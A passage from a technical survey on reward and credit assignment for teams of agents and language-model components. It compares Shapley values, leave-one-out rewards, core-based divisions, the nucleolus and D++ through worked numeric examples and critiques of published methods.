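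They tested the method on a simulated road network where cars choose between accelerating and braking. On the hardest map, 87.0 percent of runs ended without a collision, against 85.3 percent for COMA and 84.2 percent for MADDPG, a method in which each agent learns from an estimate of the shared reward. On the easiest map, MADDPG was slightly ahead. In a pursuit game, an agent's credit correlated with its closeness to the prey at 0.32, compared with 0.13 under COMA. They took this as a sign of fairness, but closeness to the prey is only a rough guide to an agent's contribution. Training compares only the sum of the agents' estimates with the team's reward and never checks an estimate against the performance of a smaller group, so the estimates could fit the data and still be far from the true Shapley values.

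Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, objected that this approach assumes agents act one after another, when they usually act at the same time. They trained a single critic for the whole team and measured how far its estimate falls when a group of agents switches to a default action. This extends the difference reward from single agents to groups. It values a group by how much the team loses without it, while the usual definition uses what the group achieves by itself. Both give the same Shapley values, because removing agents one at a time produces the same changes in value as adding them in the reverse order. Li, Kuang and colleagues reported better results than earlier methods on battles in StarCraft II, especially the harder ones. Their method is demanding because the critic has to evaluate teams with many idle agents,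 even if such teams were rare in its training.

In SHAQ, the agents' values sum to the team's value, with a learned correction for actions that aren't the best available. Wang, Gu and colleagues tested it on a game with eight predators and eight prey, where two predators had to act together to make a capture and the team lost points if one tried alone. SHAQ learned the task at every penalty size they tried, while COMA failed. On StarCraft maps, SHAQ did better than every other method they tested, except on one map where one method outperformed it.

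These results provide little evidence about exact Shapley rewards, however. In the theory behind SHAQ, all agents receive equal credit when they all act optimally, which Wang, Gu and colleagues describe as extremely fair. Each agent's credit is then a shared reward divided by the number of agents, whereas exact Shapley values usually still differ between agents. For example, if one agent is worth 0 alone, another is worth 4 alone and the two are worth 10 together, their Shapley values are 3 and 7, but SHAQ would give each of them 5.

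### Language-model teams

Researchers have used Shapley values both to train language models and to guide bargaining between agents. In *Shapley-Coop*, Hua, Chen and colleagues prompted agents to reason about their contributions and negotiate payments, without changing the models' weights. In their Escape Room game, one agent can pay 1 to pull a lever, which lets the other leave and collect 10. A selfish agent has no reason to pull it. Together the two gain 9, and neither gains anything alone, so each has a Shapley value of 4.5 and the agent that escapes owes the other 5.5. Agents that could negotiate without this reasoning cooperated only some of the time, while those that used the full method cooperated and agreed on splits close to the Shapley values.

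The final settlement formula printed in *Shapley-Coop* doesn't produce a Shapley value. It averages over groups, but for every group it uses the agent's contribution to the full team. Because the weights sum to 1, the result is the leave-one-out reward. In the Escape Room, each agent would claim 9, and together their claims would be twice the reward the pair had to share. Hua, Chen and colleagues also tried the method in a simulated software company and compared the agents' shares with a project-management measure that counts code, decisions, documents and fixes. When the team built a body-mass calculator, the chief technology officer and the programmer each received 25 percent of the reward. By the project-management measure, the officer's share would have been 5 to 12 percent and the programmer's 31 to 47 percent. Closer agreement wouldn't have confirmed that the shares were Shapley values,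 because the measure doesn't account for how the team would have done without each agent.

In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues describe how Shapley values could be used to train a team of agents, but they report no experiments. To find out how a smaller group would have done, they propose replaying a successful run until the first turn of an agent outside that group. The remaining agents then write new messages, and the missing ones produce a default output. This avoids deleting a plan but keeping the reports it led to. The method then divides each agent's Shapley value among its messages. A judge model labels each message 1, 0 or −1 according to whether it advances the agent's overall contribution, and a message gets more than an equal share if its label is above the agent's average. For an agent with a Shapley value of 0.3 and three messages labelled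 1, 0 and −1, a moderate setting of the method gives rewards of 0.175, 0.1 and 0.025.

When a run fails, the credits must sum to 0, so they provide little information about what went wrong. Yang and colleagues therefore use a different method for failed runs, which looks for the first harmful message and trains the agent to prefer a better one. They consider Shapley credit better suited to calibration in post-training than to early training, and suggest that compact models trained to predict the credits could later replace the full calculation. *Who Deserves the Reward?* goes further and trains tool-using models with Shapley-based credit.

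*SSVPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also applies the Shapley value to the steps in a single model's reasoning. It rearranges the steps of a solution into alternative chains and measures what each step adds. Dropping the steps that add nothing can then shorten the reasoning. Across seven benchmarks, the paper reports accuracy gains of up to 11.6 percent and reductions of up to 18.1 percent in the amount of text the model generates. These results concern the steps of one model, which doesn't have to divide rewards with separately trained partners.

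### Sampling orders

Exact Shapley rewards for $n$ components require the value of all $2^n$ groups, so a team of 20 would need 1,048,576 measurements. With language models, each measurement may require a new run of the system.

The standard solution is to sample orders at random. The developer starts with an empty team, adds the components in the sampled order and measures the system after each addition. One order takes at most $n$ measurements and gives one marginal contribution for every component. For a team of 20, sampling 100 orders takes at most 2,000 measurements, about 500 times fewer than exact calculation but still far more than the 21 that leave-one-out needs. Yang and colleagues point out that the developer can save more measurements by reusing stored results when several orders begin with the same components.

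Sampling gives the right answer on average, and its typical error halves each time the number of sampled orders quadruples. A component that adds 1 in a sixth of all orders and 0 in the rest has a Shapley value of 0.17. An estimate from 100 orders is typically off by about 0.04, and one from 10 orders by about 0.12. Within each sampled order, the contributions sum exactly to the system's value, as long as the developer measures each group only once. But interchangeable components can get different amounts. In the either-suffices game, a single order gives one component 1 and the other 0.

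A learning algorithm can tolerate this noise because it averages over many runs. In a simple navigation task, Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that sampling one group per estimate led to nearly the same final performance as sampling more, although training took longer. Sampling therefore makes Shapley rewards practical for many teams, but even exact Shapley rewards have a more serious problem.

### Rewarding the worse system

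A Shapley reward can lead a component to choose an action that makes the system worse, as with the searcher whose reports improved on their own but fit less well with the other searcher's. The following example shows why. Component 1 chooses between actions a and b, and component 2 has no choice.

| Component 1's action | Component 1 alone | Component 2 alone | Both | Shapley reward for 1 | Leave-one-out reward for 1 |
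|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 4 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| b | 8 | 4 | 9 | 6.5 | 5 |

The developer deploys both components, so a is the better action, with a value of 10 against 9. Component 1's leave-one-out reward is 10 − 4 = 6 under a and 9 − 4 = 5 under b, which favours a. Its Shapley reward averages what it adds when it joins first and when it joins second, which is (0 + 6)/2 = 3 under a and (8 + 5)/2 = 6.5 under b. Training on Shapley rewards would teach component 1 to choose b because it performs much better alone under b, even though it will never run alone.

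In general, a component that maximises its Shapley reward maximises the average performance of all the teams it could belong to, because every term in the formula has the form $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$ and component $i$'s action affects only $v(S\cup\{i\})$. The weights make every team size equally likely, so with ten components the full system gets only a tenth of the weight. The other nine-tenths goes to teams that the developer doesn't plan to use.

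Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue that if each agent maximises its own Shapley value, the team reaches its highest total value. They reason that the team's value is the sum of the Shapley values, so the largest possible sum is the sum of the largest possible values. This would follow if each agent's action affected only its own Shapley value. But in the example, when component 1 switches from a to b, its Shapley reward rises by 3.5 and component 2's falls by 4.5, from 7 to 2.5. Budget balance ensures that the rewards add up to the system's value, but it doesn't stop one component from gaining at another's expense.

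This argument assumes that two separate groups always do at least as well together as apart. Action b breaks this assumption, because the components are worth 8 and 4 alone but only 9 together. The problem remains even when the assumption holds. If b is worth 5 alone and 9.5 in the pair, combining the components is always worthwhile, but component 1's Shapley reward is still higher under b, at 5.25 compared with 3.

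### When smaller teams matter

Supporters can reply that smaller teams matter when components sometimes fail. If component 2 is available with probability $q$, a system that includes component 1 has an expected value of $10q$ under action a and $8(1-q)+9q=8+q$ under action b. Action b is better whenever component 2 is available less than 8/9 (about 89 percent) of the time, so a reward that values solo performance is sensible for a team that often loses members.

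Shapley's weights are rarely the right ones for this purpose, though. With two components, they amount to assuming that component 2 is missing half the time. In a team of ten, if each of a component's nine teammates works 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, all nine are available 63 percent of the time, but the Shapley formula gives the full team a weight of only 10 percent. It gives the same weight to the component working alone, which would almost never happen. Weighting each group by its actual probability would make the incentives match the way the system is used, but the rewards would no longer add up to the system's value. In the both-needed game, with each component available 95 percent of the time, each would get 0.95, for a total of 1.9. Young's theorem implies that no other symmetric rule based only on a component's own marginal contributions can make the rewards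 always add up.

Another reply is to limit the calculation to groups that make sense for the system. The Myerson value does this for components that can communicate only along certain links. If the links don't connect all the members of a group, the group is worth only the sum of what its connected parts produce. For example, suppose a planner, a searcher and a writer produce 1 together. The planner and the writer could produce 0.4 without the searcher if they could communicate, and no other smaller group produces anything. The Shapley value gives the planner and the writer 0.4 each and the searcher 0.2. If every message between the planner and the writer has to pass through the searcher, they can't produce the 0.4 without it, so the Myerson value gives each component 1/3.

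The Owen value groups related components and uses only the orders in which the members of each group arrive consecutively. In the research assistant where either searcher can find the answer, a developer might group the two searchers. The planner, the writer and the pair of searchers are then all indispensable, so each of the three gets 1/3, and the searchers split the pair's share equally, getting 1/6 each. The ordinary Shapley value gives each searcher only 1/12.

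These versions can give more sensible scores, but they don't solve the incentive problem. In the two-component example, the Owen value and the Myerson value with a link between the components both equal the Shapley value, so they still favour b. If the reward gives any weight to smaller teams that include the component, an action can raise the reward by helping those teams more than it hurts the full team. Removing all those smaller teams from the calculation leaves only the component's contribution to the full system, which is the leave-one-out reward.

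The problem disappears when a single learner collects all the credit. If one model controlled both components in the example, it would compare 3 + 7 = 10 under a with 6.5 + 2.5 = 9 under b and choose a. Budget balance makes the total credit equal to the system's value, and methods that divide one model's reward among its own actions can use this. *Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization* (Nath, Garakani and colleagues, 2026) gives credit to segments of a model's text in a form that leaves the best policy unchanged. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) proves a similar result for actions taken at different times. Neither guarantee applies when each component maximises only its own share.

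## The case for rewards no subgroup would reject

Suppose three companies each own one component in the specialist-and-duplicates game and divide their income by Shapley value, with 2/3 for the specialist and 1/6 for each helper. The specialist and one helper together get 5/6, but they could earn 1 without the other helper. If they drop the other helper and split the extra 1/6, both do better. The excluded helper can then offer to replace its rival for less, and the rival can undercut that offer. The bidding stops only when the helpers earn nothing and the specialist earns 1, which is the only division in the core.

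The main argument for core rewards is that when components have separate owners, or customers can route their work to a smaller system, a split is unlikely to last if some subgroup could earn more on its own. Yan and Procaccia (2021) made this case in *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core* to machine learning researchers, who were using the Shapley value almost exclusively. They argued that payments in a competitive market have to give every group at least what it could earn elsewhere. They also cited behavioural research in which the core predicted how people divide money in markets, while the Shapley value had weaker support.

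### When a stable split exists

A core division $x$ shares out exactly $v(N)$ and gives every group $S$ at least $v(S)$. Sometimes no division can do this. Suppose three models produce 1 together, and any two of them can produce 0.8 by checking each other's answers. Each pair must get at least 0.8. Adding up the three pairs counts every model twice, so the total reward must be at least 2.4/2 = 1.2, but there is only 1 to share.

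The Bondareva–Shapley theorem, which Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley proved independently in the 1960s, turns this calculation into a general test. Give each group a weight $\lambda_S\ge 0$ so that, for every component, the weights of the groups containing it sum to 1. The core is non-empty if and only if every such choice of weights satisfies

$$\sum_{S\subseteq N}\lambda_S\,v(S)\le v(N).$$

*Cooperative Games* explains the weights as shares of time. Each component divides one unit of time among its groups, and a group whose members spend a given fraction of their time on it earns that fraction of its value. In the example, each model spends half its time in each of its two pairs, so the three pairs together produce 3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. The core is empty exactly when some division of time like this would produce more than the full system.

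For one direction of the proof, if $x$ is in the core, then $\sum_S\lambda_S v(S)\le\sum_S\lambda_S\sum_{i\in S}x_i=\sum_i x_i=v(N)$, because each component's weights sum to 1. The other direction follows from the duality theorem of linear programming.

Convex games, in which all components are complementary, always pass the test. In 1971 Shapley proved that the core of a convex game is non-empty and contains the Shapley value. To see why, suppose the components join in any order and each is paid what it adds when it joins. When a member of a subgroup $S$ joins, the earlier members of $S$ are already there, possibly along with other components. In a convex game, those other components never reduce what the new one adds, so the members of $S$ receive at least $v(S)$ in total. Every order therefore gives a division in the core, and so does the average over all orders, which is the Shapley value.

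When components are always complementary, Shapley rewards are stable. They are not always the most equal division in the core, although Yan and Procaccia write that the two coincide in convex games. If two components are worth 0 and 4 alone and 10 together, the Shapley rewards are 3 and 7, but the core also contains the more equal division of 5 and 5.

### Leave-one-out as a ceiling

No component can receive more than its leave-one-out reward in a core division. The other components must get at least what they could produce without it, so

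$$x_i=v(N)-\sum_{j\ne i}x_j\;\le\;v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})=r_i.$$

A component with a leave-one-out reward of zero therefore cannot get a positive reward in any core division. The objection that leave-one-out gives redundant components nothing also applies to the core.

The core must be empty if the leave-one-out rewards sum to less than $v(N)$, because dividing all the value would push at least one component above its ceiling. In the either-suffices game, both ceilings are 0 but there is 1 to distribute. In the example with three models, each ceiling is 0.2, so they sum to only 0.6. Comparing this sum with $v(N)$ is the Bondareva–Shapley test with a weight of $1/(n-1)$ on each group that lacks exactly one component. If the leave-one-out rewards sum to exactly $v(N)$, they are the only possible core division, as in the specialist-and-duplicates game.

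The core can be empty even when the leave-one-out rewards, which are the most each component can receive in the core, add up to at least the total output. Suppose four components produce 1 together, any three produce 0.7, any two produce 0.6 and one alone produces nothing. The leave-one-out rewards are 0.3 each and sum to 1.2. But every pair must receive at least the 0.6 it could produce alone, so two separate pairs would need 1.2 when only 1 is available.

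The ceilings are enough to determine the core when the score is either 1 (right) or 0 (wrong) and adding components never lowers it. Each indispensable component then has a ceiling of 1, and every other component has a ceiling of 0. Harris, Prasad and Trockman (2026), in *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core*, note that the core of such a game is non-empty if and only if some component is indispensable. The indispensable components can divide the 1 in any way that gives none a negative share.

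### Adding the trainer as a player

The core of the either-suffices game is empty because each component could earn 1 alone. This isn't realistic in most AI systems, since the company that trains the components also supplies the computers and the customers. A better model may add the trainer as another player. A group made up of the trainer and the components in $S$ is worth $v(S)$, and a group without the trainer is worth nothing.

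Suppose the trainer pays each component its leave-one-out reward and keeps $v(N)-\sum_{i\in N}r_i$, which may be negative. The trainer might do better by dropping the components in some set $K$ and working only with the rest. Nobody gains from this if

$$v(N)-v(N\setminus K)\;\ge\;\sum_{i\in K}r_i\quad\text{for every }K\subseteq N.$$

Groups without the trainer produce nothing, so they can't get more on their own as long as the rewards aren't negative. Leave-one-out rewards then lie in the core of the enlarged game exactly when removing several components together always reduces the system's value by at least the sum of their leave-one-out rewards.

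The condition comes from auction theory, where the seller has the trainer's role and a bidder's gain under Clarke payments is its leave-one-out reward. Bikhchandani and Ostroy showed in *The Package Assignment Model* that the condition is necessary and sufficient for prices to support those gains. Bikhchandani, de Vries and colleagues (2002) call it "agents are substitutes" in *Ascending Auctions and Linear Programming*. They point out that it holds whenever $v$ is submodular, because losing a component then reduces the value at least as much when others have already been lost as when it is the only one lost. They compare it to a workplace in which workers do better by forming a union than by bargaining separately.

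| Game | Leave-one-out payments | Trainer keeps | In the core with the trainer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both-needed | (1, 1) | −1 | no |
| Either-suffices | (0, 0) | 1 | yes |
| Specialist-and-duplicates | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | yes |

In the both-needed game, losing both components lowers the system's value by 1, but their leave-one-out rewards sum to 2, so the condition fails. Under those rewards, the trainer would lose 1 and would rather not run the system. Many other divisions are stable, including 1/3 for each of the three players. In the either-suffices game, losing both components also lowers the value by 1, but their leave-one-out rewards sum to 0, so the condition holds. The only core division gives everything to the trainer, who is in the specialist's position, with the two components as interchangeable helpers. The original specialist-and-duplicates game also meets the condition, even though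 its specialist and helpers need each other, so the condition is weaker than submodularity.

When leave-one-out rewards are in this core, they give every component the most it could get in any core division, and the trainer the least. Ausubel and Milgrom (2001), in *Ascending Auctions with Package Bidding*, found a corresponding result for their ascending auction. If bidders bid straightforwardly, the auction ends at the core division with the lowest revenue for the seller. If the goods are also substitutes, each bidder gains its leave-one-out reward.

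Leave-one-out rewards can also be too generous in an auction when the goods aren't substitutes. Suppose two bidders would each pay 20 for one of two radio licences, and a third would pay 20 for the pair. The first two win, creating a value of 40. If either were absent, the highest possible total would be 20, so each has a leave-one-out reward of 20 and the seller gets nothing. The seller and the third bidder could do better by trading with each other. *Package Auctions and Exchanges* (2007) describes outcomes outside the core and revenue that is too low as a general problem with such auctions when goods aren't substitutes.

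### The least core and the nucleolus

If the core is empty, a developer can look for the division that comes closest to it. The least core lets every group fall short of what it could produce alone by up to $\varepsilon$, and makes $\varepsilon$ as small as possible:

$$\min_{x,\varepsilon}\ \varepsilon\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i\in N}x_i=v(N),\quad\sum_{i\in S}x_i\ge v(S)-\varepsilon\ \text{ for every }S\subseteq N.$$

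In the either-suffices game without the trainer, each component must get at least $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed shortfall. Their rewards total 1, so $1 \ge 2-2\varepsilon$, and the smallest possible shortfall is 1/2. Only an equal split achieves it. If leaving cost each owner at least 1/2, through a contract penalty or lost customers, neither would leave. If it cost them less, each would gain by leaving.

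The least core often contains many divisions, so the developer still needs a way to choose one. Yan and Procaccia take the one with the smallest sum of squared payments. The nucleolus, which David Schmeidler introduced in 1969, makes the largest shortfall of any group as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on until one division is left. When the core is non-empty, the nucleolus is in it. In the both-needed game, the nucleolus gives each component 1/2. In the research assistant where either searcher can find the answer, it gives the planner and the writer 1/2 each and the searchers nothing.

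Both methods have to account for every group, so the computation grows quickly as components are added. Yan and Procaccia proved that a random sample of groups is enough to satisfy the least core's requirements for all but a small fraction of groups, and that the sample size needs to grow only in proportion to the number of components. For the nucleolus, they proved that any comparable guarantee requires exponentially many samples in the worst case. The groups left out of the least core's guarantee can still matter. With 20 components, 1 percent of the groups is more than 10,000, and these might include the one group that could realistically leave.

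Errors in measuring $v$ can also matter a great deal. Harris and colleagues show that misjudging a tiny fraction of groups can change the smallest shortfall from 0 to 1/2. Suppose a team of 20 succeeds only if it includes all of the first ten components, but a faulty checker also passes any group that includes all of the last ten. The checker is wrong about only 1,023 of the 1,048,576 groups. The true core gives everything to the first ten, while the estimated least core gives half of the value to the last ten. (The formula printed in their paper requires both halves to be present, which would leave the shortfall at 0. The example works if either half is enough.)

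### Core rewards in machine learning

Researchers first used core payments mostly to value training data. Yan and Procaccia treated 200 artificial training examples as the players and a classifier's accuracy as $v$. They ranked the examples by estimated least-core payment or Shapley value, removed them in that order and retrained the classifier. With the same limited number of accuracy measurements, the least-core ranking identified the most and least useful examples better than rankings from two methods of estimating Shapley values. Its advantage was slight on photographs of dogs and fish.

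Later results were mixed. Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023), in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you'll love the core*, repeated the experiments and found the least core better at identifying the most valuable examples, but similar or worse at other tasks. On the artificial data, leave-one-out did about as well as either method. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) reports better results for the least core on some datasets and for Shapley on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare language models. In *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (2026), a newer least-core variant beat both Shapley and the smallest-squares version in nearly all comparisons. These experiments test how well a method ranks examples. They provide little evidence about stability, because a training example cannot leave.

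Harris and colleagues studied how to pay the owners of documents that a language model uses to answer a question, a setting where leaving is more plausible. A group of documents is worth 1 if the model can answer correctly from those documents alone. In one set of questions, which they generated with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the model can answer from either one complete document or a set of partial documents taken together. Two groups with no members in common can therefore each be worth 1, which makes the shortfall at least 1/2, as in the either-suffices game. In one example with 10 documents, their method achieved a shortfall of 0.5.

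The shortfall was about 0.64 with 32 documents per question from BrowseComp-Plus, a web research benchmark, even excluding the worst-treated 1 percent of groups. The method starts with a few groups, computes rewards, looks for groups that those rewards leave with too little, and repeats. With random searches, it typically needed about 2,200 calls to a language model, compared with 8,192 for Yan and Procaccia's sampling method. The sampling method also rewarded 72 percent of the irrelevant documents. Using a language model to choose which groups to check reduced that share to 2 percent or less, but left up to 47 percent of the documents labelled as complete answers without a reward.

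For training agents, the closest example is *Nucleolus Credit Assignment for Effective Coalitions in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025). A network estimates what each group of agents could achieve, and the training objective includes a term that depends on the largest shortfall of any group. The objective ignores smaller shortfalls, so the method is closer to the least core than to the full nucleolus. On the hardest of six StarCraft maps, the agents won more than 90 percent of battles, compared with nearly 80 percent for the next best method and at most 20 percent for the other three, including SHAQ. In a predator–prey game they learned quickly, but QMIX, which learns how to combine the agents' individual value estimates, had the best final performance. None of the four comparison methods used leave-one-out rewards, so the results don't show whether stability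 helped.

### Earning less when the group improves

Stability can also conflict with good incentives. If one group's value rises and all other values stay the same, a rule with good incentives should pay no member of that group less. In the 1985 paper that contains the uniqueness theorem for Shapley, Young proved that with five or more players, no rule can guarantee this and also always pick a core division when one exists. Housman and Clark (1998), in *Core and monotonic allocation methods*, extended the result to four players and showed that with three players, infinitely many core rules meet the condition.

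Izquierdo and Rafels prove the four-player result in *Coalitionally Monotonic Set-solutions for Cooperative TU Games* with a family of games that includes this one. Components 1 and 2 are writers, and components 3 and 4 are searchers. A well-matched writer and searcher (1 with 3, or 2 with 4) produce a value of 3, and any other pair of a writer and a searcher produces a value of 2. Any three components produce 3, all four produce 6, and no other group produces anything.

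Now suppose components 1, 2 and 3 learn to produce 6 without component 4. Component 4's leave-one-out reward falls to 0, so a core division can't give it more than 0. Component 4 can't get less than 0 either, because it could get 0 alone. With component 4, component 2 could still produce 3 and component 1 could produce 2, so component 2 must get at least 3 and component 1 at least 2. That leaves at most 1 of the 6 for component 3. If component 3 got more than 1 before, its reward falls because its own group improved.

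The same argument applies to the other three groups of three. Improving {1, 2, 4} limits component 4's reward to 1, improving {1, 3, 4} limits component 1's to 1, and improving {2, 3, 4} limits component 2's to 1. A rule that never penalizes a component for such an improvement can therefore give each component at most 1 in the original game. Those rewards total at most 4, but a core rule must distribute all 6 units, so every core rule penalizes a component in at least one of these cases.

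Shapley and leave-one-out rewards don't have this problem. When components 1, 2 and 3 improve, the Shapley reward of each rises by 1/4 and component 4's falls by 3/4. Under leave-one-out, the first three rewards stay at 3 and component 4's falls from 3 to 0. Izquierdo and Rafels quote the game theorist Michael Maschler, who wrote that people who think monotonicity is essential because it "provides incentives" should sometimes discard the core and should not recommend the nucleolus.

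Core rules can give a weaker guarantee. *Aggregate monotonic stable single-valued solutions for cooperative games* (2012) proves that some of them never lower anyone's reward when only the full system's value rises. The nucleolus lacks this property. According to Izquierdo and Rafels, Toru Hokari showed in 2000 that it can fail with four or more players, even in convex games. In *On (non-) monotonicity of cooperative solutions*, Tauman and Zapechelnyuk (2010) give a four-player economic example where they think the property is unappealing. But their example is about dividing income, whereas a component in training learns from its reward, so lowering the reward after an improvement discourages the improvement.

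### Components that cannot leave

A model that a company has trained can't take its skills to a competitor. If the same company owns every component, it isn't obvious why their rewards should satisfy the core's inequalities.

One answer is that the developer can drop components. Because the shares sum to $v(N)$, requiring that the components in $S$ get at least $v(S)$ is the same as requiring that all the others get at most $v(N)-v(S)$, which is what the system would lose without them. This matters if the payments are real expenses, such as fees to outside suppliers. If two searchers are paid 0.3 each and the system would lose only 0.5 without them, the developer saves 0.1 by dropping both. If the rewards are only numbers in a training program, dropping a component saves no money.

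Agents can also leave in a looser sense by changing whom they work with. Li, Cao and colleagues treat StarCraft units that attack the same enemy as a coalition, so a unit leaves when it switches targets. A writer that learned to ignore one of its searchers would be doing something similar. But the writer and the other searcher would not automatically receive the value they could produce by themselves. The developer's rule would still set their rewards, so whether they learn to work this way depends on how those rewards change with their actions.

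Core rewards can distort incentives here for much the same reason as Shapley rewards. In the earlier example, component 2 is worth 4 alone. Under action a, component 1 is worth 0 alone and the pair is worth 10. Under action b, component 1 is worth 5 alone and the pair is worth 9.5. The developer wants a, but the core guarantees component 1 at least 5 under b and nothing under a. The nucleolus gives component 1 the same rewards as Shapley, 3 under a and 5.25 under b, so component 1 would learn to choose b.

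If a core rule always gave component 1 its ceiling, component 1 would receive 6 under a and 5.5 under b, so it would choose a. Component 2 would then receive only the 4 it could produce alone, however much it contributed to the pair. The developer can't give both components their ceilings, because under a the ceilings are 6 and 10, and the pair produces only 10.

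## Complementary components and missing partners

The criticism that leave-one-out rewards give too little to components that need each other is wrong for any team that already works, not just for the both-needed game. When all components are complementary, a component adds more the larger the group it joins. Its leave-one-out reward is what it adds to the largest group, so it is the highest of its marginal contributions. Its Shapley reward is an average of those contributions, which can't exceed the highest one:

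$$r_i=v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})\;\ge\;\phi_i.$$

The two rewards are equal only if the component adds the same amount to every group.

Suppose any $k$ of four components produce $k^2$ together. The full system is worth 16 and any three components are worth 9, so each leave-one-out reward is 7 and the total is 28. Each Shapley reward is 4. Total leave-one-out rewards exceed the system's value by the most when the system produces nothing unless all $n$ components are present. If the full system is worth $V$, each component then gets $V$ under leave-one-out, for a total of $nV$, and $V/n$ under Shapley.

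Overpayment matters most when the rewards are real money. A supplier could then raise its pay by splitting its component into several necessary parts. In training, overpayment can still keep a team in a worse arrangement where every component is indispensable.

### When the partner is weak

The criticism is stronger for a team that is still learning. Suppose a searcher finds a figure with probability $p$, and a writer uses it correctly with probability $q$. The answer is right only if both succeed, so the system's expected value is $pq$, and neither component can produce a right answer alone. The searcher's learning signal is the rate at which its expected reward rises with $p$.

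| Reward | Searcher's expected reward | Learning signal | Signal if $q=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | $pq$ | $q$ | 0.05 |
| Leave-one-out | $pq$ | $q$ | 0.05 |
| Shapley | $pq/2$ | $q/2$ | 0.025 |

All three signals shrink toward zero as the writer gets worse. Averaging over coalitions doesn't help, because the only other coalition the searcher can join is the empty one, where it adds nothing however good its report is. A core rule that gave the searcher a fixed share $s$ of the value would have the same problem, because its signal would be $sq$.

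The weak signal is accurate, since improving the searcher helps the system little while the writer keeps failing. But the writer's signal is $p$, so when both components are weak, each slows the other's improvement. With more components, each one's signal is the product of all the others' success rates. If six necessary components each succeed 10 percent of the time, they all succeed in one run in a million. Until the first such run, every reward is 0 under all of these rules.

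Shapley rewards can help when a weak partner spoils work that has some value by itself. Suppose the searcher's report would be worth 0.2 if sent straight to the user, but a failing writer turns it into a worthless answer. The searcher's leave-one-out signal is still $q$, while its Shapley signal is $(0.2+q)/2$, or 0.125 if $q$ is 0.05. But the extra signal comes entirely from the searcher working alone, so it trains the searcher to write for users, who may want a different kind of report than the writer needs.

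### Adding copies of the agent

Robotics researchers call a task tightly coupled if it is rewarded only when several agents act together. Rahmattalabi, Chung and Tumer (2016), in *D++*, studied rovers that explore a plane and score only when enough of them observe the same site at the same time. This rarely happens by chance. Difference rewards don't help the rovers learn to do it, because if a site needs three rovers and only one is there, the team scores 0 with or without that rover. Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, still gives this as the reason for using D++ in such tasks.

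D++ adds imaginary copies of a rover and calculates how much they would improve the team's score. Zerbel and Tumer, in *The Power of Suggestion*, write the reward for $n$ copies as

$$D_{++}^{n}(i)=\frac{G(z\text{ with }n\text{ copies of }i\text{ added})-G(z)}{n},$$

where $G(z)$ is the team's actual score. Dividing by $n$ makes the reward smaller when more partners are missing. Setting $n=-1$ removes the rover instead of copying it, and the formula then gives the ordinary difference reward.

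A rover needs both kinds of reward. Once enough rovers have reached a site, more copies add nothing and the D++ reward falls to 0, but the difference reward is now positive. The algorithm therefore chooses between them:

1. Calculate the rover's difference reward.
2. Calculate its D++ reward with enough copies to complete a team, which is one fewer than the number of rovers a site needs.
3. If the D++ reward is no larger than the difference reward, use the difference reward.
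4. Otherwise, start again with one copy and keep adding copies until the D++ reward rises. Use that reward.

The following table applies these steps to a site worth 6 that needs three rovers. It leaves out a small adjustment for distance used in the rover tasks.

| Rovers at the site | Team's score | Difference reward for each | Shapley reward for each | Reward chosen by the D++ algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
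| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

A lone rover needs two copies to complete the team, so it gets 6/2 = 3. When a second rover arrives, each needs only one copy and gets 6/1 = 6. These "stepping stone" rewards give a rover a reason to go to the site before its partners have learned to. Similarly, if a developer paired the searcher with an imaginary writer that always succeeded, the searcher's signal would be 1 instead of $q$.

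Rahmattalabi and colleagues tested D++ with 12 identical rovers and 10 sites, where each site needed three rovers in one version and six in another. They also tested it with nine rovers of different types and 15 sites that each needed a particular mix of types. They reported that D++ did better than both the shared reward and the difference reward, which performed worse as the sites' requirements became stricter. They trained the rovers by evolution, using the rewards to select among mutated neural networks.

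### Partners who never arrive

D++ lacks the main guarantee of leave-one-out rewards, because a rover's D++ reward can rise when the team's score falls. Suppose there are three rovers and two sites, worth 10 and 4, and each site needs all three rovers. Two rovers are already at the site worth 4. If the third joins them, the team's score and the third rover's reward are both 4. If it goes to the other site alone, the team scores 0, but its reward is 10/2 = 5. The team would score 10 if the other two followed, but the rover gets the reward of 5 even if they don't.

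Zerbel and Tumer tested teams on two sites with these values. When there were six rovers and each site needed all six, teams trained on the shared reward or the difference reward failed in all 30 runs. D++ teams succeeded in some runs but usually split between the two sites. If three rovers go to each site, D++ gives 10/3 to each rover at the better site and 4/3 to each rover at the other. These rewards add up to 14, although the team scores 0. With five sites, D++ teams failed to coordinate effectively.

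D++ divides the reward by the number of copies, which is a poor guide to whether partners will appear. Zerbel and Tumer describe rovers that must watch every side of a structure, so a rover needs five partners at a hexagon and two at a triangle. If the structures are equally valuable, D++ gives the rover at the triangle 2.5 times as much. But if each partner appears independently 10 percent of the time, both partners will appear at the triangle in 1 of every 100 attempts on average, while all five will appear at the hexagon in 1 of every 100,000.

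The proposed solution is a supervisor that chooses the imaginary partners. It suggests helpful partners when a rover visits a site the supervisor favours and useless ones elsewhere, which reduces the stepping-stone reward at other sites to 0. In the version with three rovers, the team reached the favoured site in every run when that site was worth 10, and in 83 percent of runs when it was worth 4. The method therefore depends on the supervisor's judgement, because imaginary partners can also steer a team towards a worse result.

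A developer who trains the searcher with a stronger stand-in for the writer takes a similar risk. The stand-in might handle long, technical reports that the real writer can't use. The searcher would then learn to write such reports, which would fail in the deployed system unless the real writer improved enough to use them.

### Choosing and valuing imaginary partners

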